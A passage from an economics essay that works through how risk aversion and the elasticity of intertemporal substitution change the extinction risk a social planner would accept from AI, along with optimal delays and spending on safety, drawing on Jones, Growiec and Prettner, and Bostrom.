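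That calculation depends on preferences well outside the range where anyone has observed them. Wage studies measure what people pay to avoid risks of perhaps 1 in 10,000 at today's incomes, so they show the slope and curvature of the index φ only near current living standards. The acceptable risk also depends on φ at consumption levels several times higher, where γ might be different.

Private death and extinction are also different losses. A worker who accepts a dangerous job expects family, friends and society to carry on, and may leave money to children. Extinction would end all of this, so d could be lower for extinction than for a private death. The worker's choice also doesn't reflect the interests of people who haven't been born, and we can't infer from it whether a planner should treat one risk to everybody as worse than many separate risks.

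What people pay for safety may also reflect mistakes that a planner shouldn't copy. Trammell doubts that governments should base policy on the VSL if it rose because workers overestimated small dangers, or because death became more frightening for reasons unrelated to the quality of life. The same doubt applies to any γ that economists infer from that VSL.

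## How the choice of parameters changes the verdict on slowing AI

Nobody knows γ and σ well enough to calculate a single acceptable level of risk from AI. But we can work out which combinations of the two would justify a given gamble, and which choice would be best under each combination if society could also wait or pay to make AI safer.

### A grid of acceptable risks

As before, AI either kills everyone at once or raises growth from 2% to 10% a year forever. The effective discount rate is 2%, and every planner has the same VSL today, 325 years of consumption, or $13 million if consumption is $40,000 a year. This is the VSL of Jones's planner with η = 2. The planners differ only in their risk aversion and their elasticity of intertemporal substitution, 1/σ.

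| Substitution elasticity | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.8% | 4.9% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 38% | 13% | 1.7% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 19% | 2.5% |

To see where these numbers come from, take the middle cell. With an elasticity of 1, growth of 2% is as good as steady consumption of e^(0.02/0.02), or 2.72 times today's level, so V₀ is 2.72. Growth of 10% gives V₁ = e⁵, or 148.4. The next step is to find the d that produces the right VSL. In continuous time, the VSL relative to consumption is

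VSL/c = (1/r) × (V₀/c)^(1−σ) × A, with A = [(V₀/d)^(γ−1) − 1]/(γ−1).

When σ is 1, the middle term equals 1, so 325 = 50A and A is 6.5. With γ = 2, A is simply V₀/d − 1, which makes d equal to 2.72/7.5, or 0.362. The formula for acceptable risk then gives

p* = (1/2.72 − 1/148.4) / (1/0.362 − 1/148.4) = 13%.

Of the nine planners in the table, the four with a γ of 1 or 2 and an elasticity of 1 or 1.5 would approve a 10% risk of extinction. The other five would reject the gamble, since either an elasticity of 0.5 or a γ of 10 is enough for rejection.

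Acceptable risk rises with the elasticity for two reasons. Late growth counts for more, so the AI future is worth 3 times the ordinary one at an elasticity of 0.5 and 55 times at an elasticity of 1. The ordinary future is also worth more relative to today's consumption, so the same VSL in dollars is a smaller multiple of that future, and A falls from 13 to 6.5 to 4.3 down the table.

With γ and σ both equal to 1, the grid gives 38%, compared with 36% in Jones's model. The results differ because Jones holds the value of a year of life constant and the log planner's value of a statistical life is then 350 years of consumption.

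The grid describes choices at today's level of wealth. At that level, planners with an elasticity of 0.5 have similar limits, 7.8% if γ is 1 and 4.9% if γ is 2. If society were ten times richer and d stayed the same, these limits would fall to 6.7% and 0.5%.

### When faster growth is infinitely valuable

In the bottom row, the AI future has infinite value, which happens whenever the elasticity is at least 1/(1 − r/g), or 1.25 for 10% growth and a 2% discount rate. Consumption's contribution to lifetime value then grows at least as fast as discounting shrinks it. The threshold falls as growth rises, from 1.67 at 5% a year to 1.07 at 30%.

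Once V₁ is infinite, p* no longer depends on how much AI speeds up growth. A planner with an elasticity of 1.5 would accept the same risk for growth of 6%, 10% or 40%. For γ above 1, the formula becomes

p* = 1/[1 + (γ−1)A],

so only risk aversion and the value of life limit the gamble. With A = 4.3, the limit is 70% if γ is 1.1 and 19% if γ is 2. If γ is 1 or less, there is no limit short of certain extinction.

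The 100% in the grid deserves little weight because it depends on growth of 10% continuing forever. If growth fell back to 2% after 50 years, the planner with an elasticity of 1.5 and γ = 1 would accept a risk of 42%. For the planner with γ = 2, the acceptable risk would fall only from 19% to 18%, because consumption in the very distant future adds little to it.

### What to hold fixed when comparing planners

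The results in the grid also depend on giving every planner the same VSL. With γ = 2, raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 1.5 then raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 19%. If every planner instead had the same d, one seventh of today's consumption, the same change would lower the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 4.2%.

With d fixed, a higher elasticity makes the ordinary future more valuable while death stays just as bad, so extinction destroys more value. The value of a statistical life rises from 325 to about 1,700 years of consumption, or $68 million. The second planner is therefore cautious mainly because they value their life about five times as highly.

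The same issue affects how much of Jones's result each parameter explains. With the VSL held at 325 years of consumption, σ explains more of the fall in risk at today's wealth than risk aversion (γ) does. Raising σ alone cuts the risk from 38% to 7.8%, while raising γ alone cuts it to 13%. Risk aversion seemed to matter more when a year of life was always worth six years of consumption, but that assumption gives the planner with γ = 2 and σ = 1 a VSL of about 900 years of consumption and the planner with γ = 1 and σ = 2 a VSL of about 170.

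Economists observe the VSL, if only roughly, so it makes sense to hold it fixed when comparing planners whose preferences might all describe people today. To follow one planner as society grows richer, we should instead hold d fixed and let the VSL change. Risk aversion still determines whether the risk that planner accepts eventually vanishes.

A drawback of holding the VSL fixed is that some planners can match it only with a strange view of death. The next table shows the d, in dollars a year, that each cell of the grid requires.

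| Substitution elasticity | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0.18 | $5,700 | $47,000 |
| 1 | $160 | $14,500 | $69,000 |
| 1.5 | $1,800 | $25,000 | $90,000 |

Every planner with γ = 10 would rather be dead than live permanently on today's average consumption of $40,000 a year, and values survival only because they expect to become richer. The planner with γ = 2 and an elasticity of 1.5 would rather be dead than live permanently on $24,000 a year, which is also hard to believe.

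### Three common pairings

For a problem like this, most economists take their values of γ and σ as a pair from earlier research rather than choosing each separately. That pair largely determines their conclusions about slowing AI.

Growth models usually set γ and σ equal and above 1. Research on asset prices often combines an elasticity of about 1.5 with a γ of about 10, because this helps explain why shares have earned so much more than safe bonds. Córdoba and Ripoll's work on the value of life uses an elasticity of 0.8 and a γ of 0.57, and sets d to zero.

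That last pair, with d at zero and γ at 0.57, gives a VSL of only 93 years of consumption in this model, or $3.7 million, and an acceptable risk of 64%. Matching a VSL of 325 years requires a γ of 0.88, which is the value in the table.

| Pairing | Elasticity | γ | Acceptable risk today | If society were 10 times richer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal parameters | 0.5 | 2 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| Asset pricing | 1.5 | 10 | 2.5% | Practically zero |
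| Value of life | 0.8 | 0.88 | 25% | 25% |

The first two planners would reject a 10% risk, and the third would accept it. The asset-pricing planner places infinite value on fast growth but still accepts the least risk of the three. The value-of-life planner never becomes more cautious, because when d is zero the value of life grows only as fast as consumption.

In climate economics, *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (2015) borrows Epstein–Zin preferences from asset pricing because they better explain the extra return on shares, which is evidence of what society would pay to reduce risks to consumption. High risk aversion can then raise the carbon price, because if emissions might lead to very low consumption, the planner will pay to make that outcome less likely. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* calls this a disaster-insurance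 channel.

That argument is weaker for extinction, which takes away more than consumption. A γ of 10 fits modest gambles over income, but applying it to death requires a d of $90,000 a year. If d were one seventh of today's consumption instead, the asset-pricing planner's VSL would be about 19 trillion years of consumption. With any plausible d, a constant γ of 10 therefore can't describe both how people invest and how much they pay to stay alive. The 2.5% in the table is better treated as a sign of a problem with this pairing than as a guide to decisions about AI.

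### Why Growiec and Prettner's planner is so cautious

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner compare ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with much faster growth under transformative AI, which they define as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They use a single curvature parameter, θ, so γ and σ are equal, and suggest Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences for future research.

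In the preferred case, utility has a curvature of 1.5, the discount rate is 3% and AI raises growth to 30% a year. The planner then accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. That limit rises to 45% with log utility (a curvature of 1) and falls to about 0.001% with a curvature of 2.

The fall is so steep because of both the curvature and the point where utility is zero. The model sets that point at the minimum consumption needed for survival, which plays the same role as d. The results for log utility imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. As the curvature rises, the implied value of life also rises and soon exceeds what any study of wages or surveys supports.

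The table shows what a year of life is worth in their model, and what the acceptable risk would be if a year of life were worth six years of consumption, as Jones assumes.

| Curvature | Growiec and Prettner's acceptable risk | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Acceptable risk if that value is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 7.8% |

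With a conventional value of life, their preferred planner would accept a risk more than 50 times as high. Higher curvature still makes the planner more cautious, but the planner no longer rejects almost every risk.

Growiec and Prettner also consider a curvature of 0.7, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.4. At a 3% discount rate, a future with growth of 10% or more is then infinitely valuable, and the planner develops AI at any risk short of certain extinction. Keeping σ at 0.7 but raising γ to 2 would cut the highest risk the planner accepts from 100% to about 0.001%, given their minimum level of consumption. So their most extreme result comes from the low γ, although the low σ makes the future infinitely valuable.

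They also calculate how long humanity would have to survive for the planner to accept AI if extinction were certain on a known date. With their preferred discount rate and AI growth, the answer is 42 years for log utility, 196 years for a curvature of 1.5 and 379 years for a curvature of 2. The planner faces no gamble because the date is known, so if the parameters were separate, these figures would apply to σ of 1, 1.5 and 2, whatever the value of γ.

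Someone who would give up a long future for a few rich decades before a catastrophe is impatient or tolerates uneven consumption over time, but need not like gambling. Growiec and Prettner suggest that political leaders and the heads of AI companies may be unusually willing to accept existential risk. If so, that willingness would affect how they judge an uncertain catastrophe, but not one that is certain to happen.

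### Whether to wait

So far the choice has been between adopting AI now and never adopting it. Jones points out that it may be better to delay until the danger can't be reduced any further, and only then apply the test for acceptable risk. Someone who opposes adopting AI today may therefore still want to adopt it later.

Suppose launching AI today carries a 10% risk of extinction, and that risk falls at a rate of 10% a year while society waits, halving about every seven years. Ordinary growth of 2% continues in the meantime, and nothing else threatens humanity. Society chooses when to launch and faces the risk that remains on that date. To value a plan, the planner first finds the certainty equivalent of the gamble at launch, then uses σ to combine it with consumption during the wait.

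| Elasticity | γ | Acceptable risk, now or never | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 7.8% | 13 years | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.9% | 23 years | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.8% | Never launch | – |
| 1 | 1 | 38% | 4 years | 6.4% |
| 1 | 2 | 13% | 36 years | 0.3% |
| 1 | 10 | 1.7% | Never launch | – |

The planner with an elasticity of 1 and γ = 2 would take a 10% risk if the only alternative were to give up AI. But if waiting is possible, the same planner waits 36 years, until the risk has fallen to about 0.3%. So being willing to take the risk in a now-or-never choice is not a reason to oppose a pause.

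A higher elasticity can make a planner accept more risk from AI but also wait longer before adopting it. At γ = 2, raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 1 increases the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 13% and lengthens the best delay from 23 to 36 years. The higher elasticity makes safe AI much more valuable, but even a small risk of extinction removes much of that value. A 1% risk reduces the value of the AI future from 148 times today's consumption to 29 times if the elasticity is 1, but only from 6 to 4.3 times if it is 0.5. A planner with the higher elasticity therefore has more reason to wait for the last percentage point of risk to be removed. At γ = 1, a small risk removes less of the value, and the greater value of safe AI shortens the best delay.

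The planners with γ = 10 never launch AI, even though its risk falls by 10% a year, because the risk they will accept falls by about 18% a year. Ordinary growth makes them richer and therefore more cautious. Faster safety progress could lead them to launch it.

With an elasticity of 1.5 and γ = 2, infinite value means that no launch date is best. The planner prefers launching today to never launching, but always prefers to wait a little longer, because the gamble gains value from the shrinking risk faster than discounting reduces it. A planner who keeps postponing never gets AI. This happens whenever the risk falls at 6% a year or more. At γ = 1, every launch date gives an infinitely good future, so the model can't rank the dates.

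The case for these delays assumes that waiting is safe. If existing technology is dangerous, faster progress can reduce total risk, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue, and long waits become less attractive.

If AI would extend lives, waiting also means that some people die before they can benefit. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive today, who have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence succeeded, they would live for about 1,400 more years. Launching immediately then increases their life expectancy as long as the risk of universal death is below 97%. Bostrom also finds that if safety improves with time, waiting is often worthwhile, but the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow.

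Bostrom applies risk aversion to quality-adjusted years of life instead of consumption, with a coefficient of 0.26 taken from health research. In the simple choice above, this would lower the acceptable risk from 97% to about 93%. In the timing model, it lengthens the best delays somewhat. No parameter in the model represents aversion to uneven consumption, so σ has no counterpart.

If the coefficient is 1 or more, standard power utility makes immediate death infinitely bad, because it leaves zero years of life. No risk of it would then be acceptable. The short delays Bostrom recommends therefore depend on a low coefficient as well as on the lives lost by waiting.

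Making life after superintelligence better has a limited effect in this model. Bostrom finds that some risks would still justify waiting even if that life were 10,000 times better, because the main concern would then be to maximise the chance of reaching it. The planner with an elasticity of 1.5 and γ = 2 keeps waiting for much the same reason.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* reports danger and cost separately, so it can study pauses without using γ or a value of life. In its main scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance that humanity permanently loses control. A policy that delays development by at most a year and puts spare computing power into safety research cuts this chance to 8% if that research is only just productive enough to meet the policy's safety limits. The policy costs 13% of the value that customers would get from AI services over five years.

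The paper uses a square root to value each month of service, which corresponds to a σ of one half for the timing of services. This choice affects how much customers mind an interruption but not how bad the catastrophe would be. A planner still needs γ and a value of life to judge whether the result is good enough.

If losing control is as bad as extinction and success raises growth from 2% to 10%, only the planner with γ = 1 and an elasticity of 1.5 would accept the 75% risk. Slowing down, which lowers the risk to 8%, would make AI worth having for three more: the planner with γ = 1 and an elasticity of 1, and the two with γ = 2 and an elasticity of 1 or 1.5. The other five would still refuse, although the one with γ = 1 and an elasticity of 0.5 would accept a risk of up to 7.8%.

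### How much to pay for safety

If AI is going ahead anyway, willingness to pay is a more useful measure than acceptable risk. Growiec and Prettner ask what share of consumption the planner would give up every year forever to remove the danger. Even with log utility, the planner would give up 87.5% to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They report this share only for log utility because planners with higher curvature would either reject AI or give up nearly everything.

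The same calculation is possible with separate parameters. If m is the certainty equivalent of the gamble, the planner would give up a share 1 − m/V₁ of consumption to make success certain. For a 10% risk and the planners in the grid, the shares are:

| Elasticity | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| 1 | 65% | 98% | 98% |

Planners who disagree about adopting AI can still agree that safety is worth paying for. With γ = 2, a planner whose elasticity of intertemporal substitution is 1 accepts more risk than one whose elasticity is 0.5, but would also pay more to remove it. The first planner values safe AI more, and so has more to gain both from adopting AI and from making it safe.

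These shares are not realistic budgets. Giving up 98% of consumption would leave people with $800 a year at first, and this is worthwhile in the model only because growth of 10% would eventually make up for the loss. The calculation also assumes that money can remove the whole danger.

Jones's 2025 paper is closer to an actual spending decision. Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade and that spending could eliminate at most half of it. Spending has diminishing returns, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the risk that money can affect. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP each year for the decade, even if people give no weight to future generations. Giving some weight to a future generation as large as the present one raises this to 29.5%.

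Jones uses a curvature of 2 but sets the value of remaining life directly, at 180 years of consumption. Curvature therefore affects only how much it hurts to give up consumption during the decade of spending, which is the role of σ. When the risk is this small and γ is moderate, risk aversion matters mainly through the value of life, which Jones has already fixed.

Changing the curvature in Jones's equation has little effect on the best share of GDP, which is 18.8% if σ is two thirds, 18.0% if σ is 1 and 15.8% if σ is 2. But over the same range of elasticities, the acceptable risk in the grid goes from 4.9% to 19% when γ is 2, and from 7.8% to 100% when γ is 1.

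The productivity of safety spending matters much more. If money could eliminate only a fifth of the risk instead of half, the best share of GDP to spend would fall from 15.8% to 5.9%. Jones also runs 10 million simulations that vary the size of the danger, the value of life, the time available and how well spending works. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP, but it is zero in about a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it.
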